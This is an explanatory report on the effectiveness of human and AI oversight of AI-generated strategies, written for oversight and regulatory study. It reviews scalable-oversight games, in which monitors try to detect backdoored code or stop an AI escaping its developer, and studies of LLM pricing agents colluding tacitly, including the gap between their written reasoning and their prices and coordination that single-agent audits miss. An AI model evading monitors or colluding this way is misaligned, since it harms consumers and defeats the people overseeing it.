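The approver needs to know the strategy's aim, the evidence for it, which options the system rejected and what errors it has made in similar cases. They need enough time, because nobody can check a plan with forty assumptions in a minute. They have to be competent in the field and know how this type of system tends to fail. They also need the authority to refuse, even when a superior wants the strategy to go ahead, and refusing must not put them at a disadvantage. An officer who has to write two pages to justify a refusal but nothing to justify an approval has a reason to approve that is unrelated to the plan.

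*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) draws on moral philosophy to reach a similar list. It holds that effective overseers have the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit their role. An exhausted reviewer may lack self-control, and one whose pay depends on the number of approvals may have the wrong intentions.

### What fast review costs

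Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and never rejects a correct one. The figures below are invented.

| | Five minutes each | 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 83 hours | 8 hours |
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 10% |
| Errors that pass | 25 | 45 |
| Share of approved recommendations that are wrong | 2.6% | 4.5% |

Without any review, 5 percent of the recommendations would be wrong. The fast review is therefore barely better than no review, and 45 errors now have a person's approval. The slow review takes 75 hours longer and catches 20 more errors, which is nearly four hours per additional error. A retailer might decide that discounts on umbrellas don't justify that much time, but a list of targets easily would.

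Organisations usually know how long their reviewers take but not how many errors they catch. They can find out by adding to the queue some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject, as long as somebody stops any wrong ones the reviewers approve from taking effect.

### How explanations affect acceptance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Explanations should reduce it, since they give the reviewer something to check. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), with about 100 crowdworkers per condition. Participants either classified 50 product reviews as positive or negative or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test, and they earned more for correct answers. All assisted groups saw an AI's recommendation and its confidence, and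 some also saw an explanation.

People judging beer reviews alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the AI was right 84 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level reached 89 percent. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88 percent, which was not a significant difference. But for both the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also tried adding the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with doubtful recommendations, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

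Explanations written by language models read much better than the highlighted phrases that participants saw for the beer reviews, but newer studies found similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations made people rely more on the AI without improving their average accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on right ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. But people accepted about six in ten wrong recommendations with or without explanations. They overrode 40.0 percent without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

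An organisation that adds explanations to its approval screen should therefore expect more approvals. It has to measure separately whether they are better ones.

### Comparing people, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as approving or rejecting a strategy.

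The result depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI did better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. On pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

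This complicates approval, because organisations usually adopt an AI-generated strategy when it outperforms their own staff. But the experiments scored people on the same measure as the AI. A pricing manager who refuses a collusive price lowers the firm's profit, so the refusal would count as a loss on that measure. The results are a reason not to ask the approver to redo work that the system does better, but they don't count against asking whether the aim is right or whether the strategy harms others.

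The same researchers have since built an automated version of their review. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds a similar pattern. People working with AI showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a loss of 0.35 against whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations had made no significant difference in the earlier review, but here they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Those gains don't show that people got better at rejecting wrong advice. These associations are exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

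### Effort, expertise and time pressure

Reviewers reject less often when rejecting takes even a little extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, though the researchers had prepared the figures. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one, which took a little reading and typing. They rejected fewer values than the other half and let more wrong ones pass, but their overall accuracy did not fall because they also rejected fewer correct values. Refusing is far harder when it delays an operation or annoys a superior, but the experiment cannot show how much more that would discourage reviewers.

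Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10 percent made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. The type of error mattered even more, since participants caught 82 percent of misspelt figures but only 31 percent of errors they could catch only by understanding the reporting rules. A reviewer may likewise spot a mistyped price in a strategy but miss a false assumption about how rivals will respond.

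Experts seem to resist bad advice better than non-experts, at least on familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks in their own field. When such experts did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. Many of the other participants were crowdworkers with no stake in the result.

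Experts still make these mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, they gave up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. In another 29, the advice led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

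Some remedies have worked in experiments. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people rely less on wrong advice when the procedure makes them deliberate or when they have something to gain from checking, though they tend to prefer procedures that don't make them deliberate. An organisation that chooses its approval software by asking staff which version they prefer may therefore choose a less effective one. Showing sources can also help people reject wrong answers from a language model.

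### West Point cadets and the public

Evidence about soldiers is scarce. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

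The main analysis used the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of the trials with AI advice, and cadets in 3.9 percent. The rates were 18.2 and 8.3 percent in the trials where the advice was wrong, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answer. Adjusting for practice scores solves part of this problem, but the public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

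They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 45.1 and 44.4 percent of trials. These figures are hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, they seem to include cases where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who rightly kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they read that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so a vendor's empty assurance might have had the same effect. The experiment also didn't include the orders, fatigue and enemy that officers face when they approve real plans.

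### Help from other AI systems

A second AI system can direct the reviewer's attention by looking for flaws in the first system's proposals, a method called critique. Suppose the critic flags 100 of the 1,000 recommendations from the earlier example, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. The reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged recommendation and catches half of the 40 errors. That takes about 8 hours and lets 30 errors through, compared with 45 when the reviewer spends the same 8 hours glancing at everything. Ten of the 30 were never flagged, so nobody looked at them. If the critic has the same blind spots as the system it checks, the worst errors may be among those ten.

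In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The method works only if true arguments tend to be more persuasive than false ones. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version with 192 people. Each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, then questioned a language model they knew was right most of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers.

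Participants were right about 55 percent of the time before they consulted the model and 71 percent afterwards. They would have scored 75 percent by always accepting the model's answer. The two-sided arguments made no significant difference overall, but people who had read them did better when the model was wrong, which is when an approver's judgment matters most. In a second study, participants researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

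The tests so far involve people judging systems of modest ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the overseen system becomes stronger than its overseer. They had language models play games in which one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

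p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The overseer wins half its games when the ratings are equal and one in eleven when it is rated 400 points lower.

A model's rating in a particular game also depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They assumed that the game rating stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again when more ability no longer helps. The slope can differ between the overseer and its opponent. They used the fitted lines to estimate the overseer's chance of winning when its opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

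| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true answer after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help other players find the one who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from its developer | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks best, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The wargame is a role-play about a fictional AI company over five simulated months, in which a third model narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped. It has nothing to do with armies, so it provides little evidence about whether an officer could find a flaw in an operational plan.

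The estimates already allow for help from intermediate systems. A weak overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on, but every step has to succeed. Suppose both sides gain equally from general ability, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. A single step then succeeds 50 percent of the time against a system 400 points ahead. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. Without the overseer's advantage, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps 6 percent.

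Researchers told these models to misbehave in simple games, so the percentages do not predict results in real deployments. The differences between the games are more useful for choosing checks. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did not. An organisation should therefore prefer checks in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the system being checked. For example, it could require a system to support each claim with a record that anyone can look up, instead of asking a second model to search a finished plan for hidden faults.

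### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made some of these conditions law. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or protects a reviewer who refuses.

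Ben Green had criticised rules of this kind before the Act passed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the rules therefore do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and shifting the blame to the person at the end of the process. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

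A study by the European Commission's own researchers supports part of this criticism. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from a fair or a biased AI. They followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

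Defenders of oversight reply that its failures depend on conditions that people can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* identifies factors in the system's design, the person and the working environment that help or hinder an overseer, and applies them to Article 14. The results for cadets and medical experts give this reply some support. *Better Together* adds that oversight serves fairness in a wider sense, including accountability and empathy, so its value doesn't depend only on how many errors it catches. That is a reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't answer Green's point that the person may take the blame for a system they could not control. Both replies are compatible with his demand for evidence, and a test with planted errors would be one way to meet it.

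Article 14 applies to few of the strategies that armed forces, traders and campaigns use. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not govern how a commander approves a strike. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading or the pricing of ordinary goods. Financial regulation sets the rules on matters such as kill switches for trading software.

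Political campaigns are the exception, because the list includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. It leaves out systems whose output voters do not encounter directly, such as tools that organise a campaign or improve its logistics. A chatbot that argues with voters would therefore count as high-risk, but software that plans routes for canvassers would not. A program that drafts messages for staff to edit and send is harder to classify, because voters see its words only after a person has approved them.

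These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the listed uses, which include influencing voters, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

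## Detecting collusion between pricing agents

The seller's own compliance staff or a competition authority usually oversees pricing software. They have to find out whether a high price reflects high costs, strong demand or collusion.

### Measuring collusion in a two-firm market

Most experiments on pricing agents use the simulated market in which Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4. If two firms charge p₁ and p₂, the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1 is

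q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁ per potential customer.

At the competitive or Nash price of about 1.47, where neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, each firm earns about 0.22. At the monopoly price of about 1.92, each earns about 0.34. Researchers score collusion by where the average profit lies between these two levels:

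Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

If the firms earn 0.28 on average, Δ is 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5, so they have captured half of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

A negative score does not always mean low prices. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran a version of this market with four sellers, where the monopoly price is 2.05. When all four used OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano, the average price was 2.62. The average score was −0.15, mostly because prices drifted so high that many customers bought nothing. An auditor should therefore look at prices as well as the score.

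High prices are hard to keep up because each firm can gain by undercutting the other. If both charge 1.92, one can raise its profit from 0.34 to about 0.41 by cutting its price to 1.66. But if the cut leads to a single round at the competitive price, the firm loses 0.12, more than it gained, so the threat of even a short price war makes the cut unprofitable.

### How agents learn to punish price cuts

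Agents can learn to make this threat without anyone programming it. Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, keeps a table with a Q-value for every action in every situation. After each round, the agent updates the value of the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the profit the agent just earned, s′ is the new situation, a′ is any action available there, and α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The factor γ makes later profits count for less.

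Suppose the situation includes both firms' latest prices. An agent that cuts to 1.66 earns 0.41 immediately, but if its rival tends to respond with low prices, the new situation has low Q-values and the update makes the cut less attractive. The rival has a reason to respond, because it earns only about 0.20 if it stays at 1.92 but 0.29 if it matches the cut. If both agents later try higher prices again and profit from them, the updates favour a return to 1.92.

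In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found that Q-learning agents consistently reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. The agents punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to cooperation. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand, the number of firms and the amount of uncertainty.

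Economists still disagree about what such experiments prove. Lee cites studies in which agents seemed to collude only because they stopped experimenting before discovering that a lower price would earn them more. In other studies, the result depended on details of the learning rule. Bichler and colleagues found that PPO, a different reinforcement-learning method, moved towards the competitive price even in markets like the one above.

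Language models don't need long training in a particular market, which makes them more practical for sellers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes how Fish and colleagues investigated why their agents kept prices high. They compared instructions to avoid anything that would undermine profitability with instructions that mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. Prices were higher under the first instructions, and the agents also expressed more concern about price wars in their written plans.

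To test whether concern about price wars affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished simulations to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a higher price than it had in the original run. This is good evidence that the written plans influenced the price, and nobody could run the same test on a human manager. The agents also tended to raise or lower their prices after a rival did. That fits a strategy of reward and punishment, although an agent that simply copied its rival would produce a similar pattern.

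Garra repeated the main experiment with the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Under the first version of the instructions, prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs, but above the monopoly level in only about 5 percent. Under the second version, prices ended above the competitive level in only 29 percent of runs. The wording therefore affected prices in this model too, but the near-monopoly profits from the main experiment did not recur.

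### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Because stations that choose to adopt may differ from others in ways that affect their margins, they used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate the effect of the software.

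Margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at local monopolies. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, monopolies should have benefited too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted the software. In the working-paper version, Assad and co-authors estimated the increase at 28 percent where both of two competing stations had adopted it.

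This pattern fits tacit collusion, but margins alone cannot show what strategy produced it. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one developer, a2i Systems. Competitors with similar pricing rules might reach high prices more easily, or the developer might have designed the rules with the whole market in mind.

### Inspecting the agents' reasoning

A language-model agent can write out its reasoning, which gives an auditor more to examine than prices and margins. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tests whether reading this text would reveal collusion. Lee and Park had each of nine models play against copies of itself for 300 rounds in the two-firm market, then compared the causes each agent stated with those its behaviour suggested.

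Another language model read the chain of thought for every round and listed the causal claims in it, such as that the rival's price affects the agent's sales. Lee and Park drew these claims as arrows in a graph. They checked 40 of the texts by hand and found that 87 percent of the listed claims were correct and that the lists included 93 percent of the claims in the texts.

Lee and Park built a second graph from the data. It has an arrow from the rival's price to the agent's price if adding the rival's past prices to the agent's own improves a forecast of the agent's next price. Statisticians call this relationship Granger causality. Lee and Park also used another method that allows for indirect effects and for changes that happen in the same round.

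They then measured how well the graphs matched. J is the share of all links that appear in both graphs, and φ is the share of these common links whose arrows point the same way. Together they give a faithfulness score:

C = (3J + 2φ + 1) / 6.

GPT-5 had a J of 0.917 and a φ of 0.935, so its C was 0.937, the highest of the nine models. It still charged more than the competitive price, with an average Δ of 0.561. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive, with a Δ of 0.978, and had a faithfulness score of 0.678. Faithfulness and collusion had no statistically significant relationship across the nine models, but nine is too few to rule out a relationship.

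Lee and Park also compared the agents' stated intentions with their prices. The match was closest for the two Claude models, so a regulator looking for cooperation could have recognised it from their reasoning. The measure of intentions is crude because it searches the text for certain words and compares each price with the rival's previous one. An agent that keeps its price at 1.92 while its rival does the same therefore counts as neutral.

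The experiment was a simulation with identical agents and only six or ten runs per model. With three firms, Sonnet's average Δ fell to 0.359 and GPT-5's to 0.271, and results varied widely between runs. The scores for two firms may also be too high. The paper's appendix lists the Nash and monopoly profits as 0.183 and 0.316, but the market's formula gives 0.22 and 0.34. The paper also reports an average Δ of 1.042 for Sonnet under one set of instructions, which is above the maximum of 1. If Lee and Park used the profits in the appendix, the corrected two-firm scores would be about 0.79 for Sonnet and 0.30 for GPT-5, both still above the competitive level.

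Searching for suspicious words works no better. Lee counted terms in the short plans and notes that agents wrote in his four-seller markets. DeepSeek agents used forms of "collude" or "collusion" in 34 percent of their entries, compared with 23 percent for Gemini and 21 percent for Claude. An auditor who ranked agents by these words would have investigated DeepSeek first, but markets with four DeepSeek agents had the lowest average Δ of the three, at 0.24, compared with 0.72 for Gemini and 0.79 for Claude.

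### Testing each agent's prices separately

Lee and Park recommend that regulators audit prices and use the agents' reasoning only as additional evidence. The simplest price test compares one agent's prices with what a competitive agent would charge. This can catch agents that price too high, like those of Fish and colleagues. But Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that no test that examines only one agent at a time can detect another kind of coordination.

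The proof concerns auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Suppose two agents bid for the same item, and a competitive agent's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the bids are independent, the chance that both are below x is x², so the highest bid averages 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If the two bids always match, the highest bid averages 1/2. The seller loses a quarter of its revenue, even though each agent's bids are still spread evenly between 0 and 1. Matching can also raise prices when the two agents are sellers. If each seller's price is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and customers always buy at the lower price, they pay 1/2 on average when the prices match, compared with 1/3 when the prices are independent.

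A test that examines one agent at a time and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest agents will also flag 5 percent of these colluding agents. More data cannot help, because each agent's history looks exactly like an honest one. An auditor has to compare the agents with each other. The proof assumes that the agents' shared influence changes independently from one round to the next. An influence that persists for several rounds leaves a pattern in each agent's own bids that a single-agent test can detect.

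Pricing agents can coordinate without communicating, and their owners may not know about it. Two firms that use the same language model may get similar bids because the model responds to the same information in similar ways. Xu and colleagues tested this in a simulated auction with 20 models from 19 developers, each run under three prompts. They removed the part of each bid that public information about the items could explain, then measured the correlation between the parts that remained.

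At a low setting for randomness, agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from 0.030 to 0.078. Agents running on different models had a correlation of 0.0001. The average effect is real but weak, and the correlation ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 across developers. An effect this weak would cost a seller far less than the perfectly aligned bids in the example. It also faded as the researchers increased the randomness of the models' answers, and it disappeared at a setting of 1.0, the default for many models. Regulators could therefore consider requiring more randomness, although this would also make individual bids less predictable for the firms.

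Comparing agents with each other creates a different problem, because honest bids can be correlated too. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, where specialised firms called builders compete to supply the next block of transactions. Many pairs of the 39 builders had strongly correlated bids even after the researchers removed the influence of public information. A test that wrongly flagged only 5 percent of the pairs treated as honest would have to ignore correlations below a certain threshold. That threshold ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, depending on which pairs were excluded as likely to have the same operator.

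More data barely lowered the threshold for detecting collusion. Among 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions, using thirty times as many auctions cut the correlation expected by chance from 0.153 to 0.028, but the 95th percentile of the observed correlations fell only from 0.910 to 0.893. Xu and colleagues estimate that five colluding builders could take between 4.6 and 10.6 percent of the sellers' revenue without standing out.

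The Ethereum builders were not using language models, so neither experiment shows such models colluding undetected in a real market. The researchers also could not confirm that all the pairs they treated as honest really were. If some were colluding, the true threshold would be lower.

### Regret-based audits

An auditor can also check whether a seller repeatedly passed up profitable price changes. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) bases such an audit on calibrated regret. To calculate it, the auditor replaces each price the seller used with another, such as every 1.92 with 1.66, and works out what the seller would have earned if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. The regret is the gain per round from the best set of replacements.

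In the two-firm market, a seller that always charges 1.92 alongside its rival has a regret of about 0.07, because a different price would have earned it 0.41 instead of 0.34. If both always charge 1.47, no other price would earn the seller more, so its regret is zero. A colluding seller fails the audit because it gives up the extra profit to avoid retaliation, which the regret calculation leaves out.

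A weaker version of regret compares the seller's profit only with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Bichler and colleagues point to a proof that in markets where the cheapest seller takes every customer, sellers can have no regret by this measure and still keep prices high. But if both sellers have no calibrated regret, competition pushes their average profits down to at most one price step above cost.

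The auditor sets a limit on regret, say 0.02. A seller whose true regret is at or below the limit should pass with high probability. A seller should fail with high probability if its estimated regret is at least twice the limit, even when calculated using the plausible cost most favourable to the seller. Neither result is guaranteed between these levels.

The result depends heavily on what the regulator knows about costs. A price of 1.92 would be competitive if the product cost about 1.53 to make instead of 1, so a regulator must rule out that cost before calling the price collusive. Experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) confirmed that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs could miss prices above the competitive level.

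The original audit also worked only for algorithms that gave every possible price some chance, which could force a seller to try prices it knew were bad. The refined version drops this condition, but the seller must still record the probability of each price it might have charged. A language-model agent that outputs a single price leaves no such record, although an auditor could estimate the probabilities by running the agent many times on the same input.

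Xu and colleagues argue that regret audits would miss the coordinated bids too. Honest agents' bids vary partly at random, which causes some regret, and in simulations the coordinated bids caused no more regret than honest ones. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest agents would therefore pass the colluding ones. Xu and colleagues have not proved this in general, and it holds only if honest bids are far enough from the most profitable ones.

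### Counting independent decision-makers

Since honest and colluding firms can leave the same traces, Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. Four equal competitors give an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If three of them turn out to share an operator, the index rises to 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

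On one day of Ethereum auctions, counting 40 bidders separately gave an index of 0.066, based on how often each had the leading bid. Public labels showed that some operators ran several bidders, and grouping these by operator reduced the count to 23 and raised the index to 0.228. Also grouping bidders with very similar bids raised it to 0.278.

Bid similarity alone did not reliably show which bidders shared an operator. At one setting, grouping bidders by similarity split one operator's five bidders and merged two separate operators. A competition authority could learn more by asking firms which pricing software and language model they use. But it should not automatically treat all of a vendor's customers as a single decision-maker, because agents with the same model but different prompts were only weakly correlated in the auction experiment.

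### When the agents differ

Most of these experiments use identical agents, but real competitors often have different software, data and goals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of different agents in the standard market. The agents ran on an open version of DeepSeek-R1, with 10 runs for each combination. In the table, a patient agent's instructions give weight to future profits, while a short-sighted agent's count only the current round. The last column shows what Δ would be if both agents charged the average price.

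| Agents | Average price | Above competitive price | Approximate Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 0.9 |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 0.9 |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 1.62 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, only one of which sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.4 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |

Differences in patience and data weakened collusion but did not eliminate it. Even a price 10 percent above the competitive level gives the firms about half of the extra profit they would earn as a monopoly.

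The role of data follows from the threat of punishment. If a price cut brings a one-time gain g, and a rival that notices it starts a permanent price war costing L per round, the cut doesn't pay as long as

γ ≥ g / (g + ρL),

where γ is the weight the firm gives to the next round's profit and ρ is the chance that the rival notices. In the standard market, g is about 0.07 and L about 0.12. A rival that always notices can deter any firm whose γ is at least about 0.4. If it notices only a quarter of cuts, γ has to be about 0.7.

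Pairing a language-model agent with a Q-learning agent prevented stable collusion for 1,000 rounds, although prices ended 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. Adding sellers also seemed to bring prices closer to that level. Prices were about 46 percent above it with three sellers, 23 percent with four and 15 percent with five. Keppo and colleagues report smaller increases of 36, 11 and 3 percent because they compared all of these prices with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, and the competitive price falls as sellers join the market.

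Lee's experiment suggests that which models are in a market matters more than how varied they are. He tested four small models, each from a different developer, in markets with four sellers. The sellers either all used the same model, were split evenly between two models, or each used a different one. He ran every combination 20 times. The average Δ was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents scored 0.92, higher than markets with either model alone. The market with four different models scored 0.02, but even this drop was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

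Gemini always opened with the highest price and tended to keep the market's prices up, but it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that slightly undercut it. Regulators should therefore not assume that the firm that led a price increase benefits most from collusion.

### What competition law can reach

Even convincing evidence of tacit collusion may not be enough to bring a legal case. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate instead of competing. Both allow firms to watch their rivals' prices and respond independently. Two firms that separately bought agents like those Fish and colleagues studied would probably break neither rule, even if prices stayed near the monopoly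 level.

Other rules do not require an agreement, but they are hard to apply to high prices alone. Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold together, but authorities rarely bring cases just because prices are high. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair methods of competition". But in 1984 an appeals court overturned its order against makers of petrol additives whose practices had made price cuts less likely. The court required evidence that the firms intended to restrict competition or had no independent business reason for the practices. An agent's written plan to avoid a price war might help show intent, if a court accepted the plan as the firm's own.

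Authorities can also block a merger that would make tacit collusion easier. Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews consider whether the deal would give competitors the same pricing objectives, not only whether it would give them the same algorithm.

Competition law applies more readily when an algorithm carries out or supports an agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, a booking system shared by travel agencies had announced a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court may presume an agency took part in collusion if it knew of the message and did not distance itself from it.

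In the United States, the Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 over software that recommended rents to competing landlords using their confidential data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 restricts the use of such data. Keppo and colleagues see their results on data access as support for the theory behind the case. The support is indirect because their experiment withheld a rival's past prices from one seller and did not involve confidential data.

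Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has explicitly prohibited firms from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and from coercing others to follow its recommendations. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as one that draws on competitors' data and is used by two or more parties. New York has banned software that coordinates rents between landlords. Neither law clearly covers competitors whose separate agents settle on high prices by themselves.

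Lawmakers could also make high prices less profitable without requiring proof of an agreement. Garra simulated a rule that deducted expected damages from the agents' profits when prices were too high, which brought prices close to the competitive level. A warning in the prompt had a smaller effect, while adding a new seller at random had the largest. But a regulator can't calculate damages without knowing the competitive price, which depends on the same cost data that regret audits often lack.

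## Supervising AI trading while it runs

A trading firm usually tests a new strategy on recorded prices, which don't change in response to the strategy's trades. Suppose a fund's agent sells $100 million of shares whenever their price falls 2 percent in an hour, and the test shows that selling early avoids larger losses. In live trading, the sale itself pushes the price down another 0.3 percent. If ten funds run agents with the same rule, they sell $1 billion at once. The price might then fall another 3 percent and trigger agents at other funds that sell after a fall of 4 or 5 percent, even though every one of these agents passed its test.

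*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a market can work well even when individual traders are naive, but only if they make their mistakes independently. Agents that learned from similar data, or run on the same model, may all make the same mistake. A firm can't discover this shared weakness by testing its own agent, because it doesn't know what its rivals use.

### Speculators that learn to hold back

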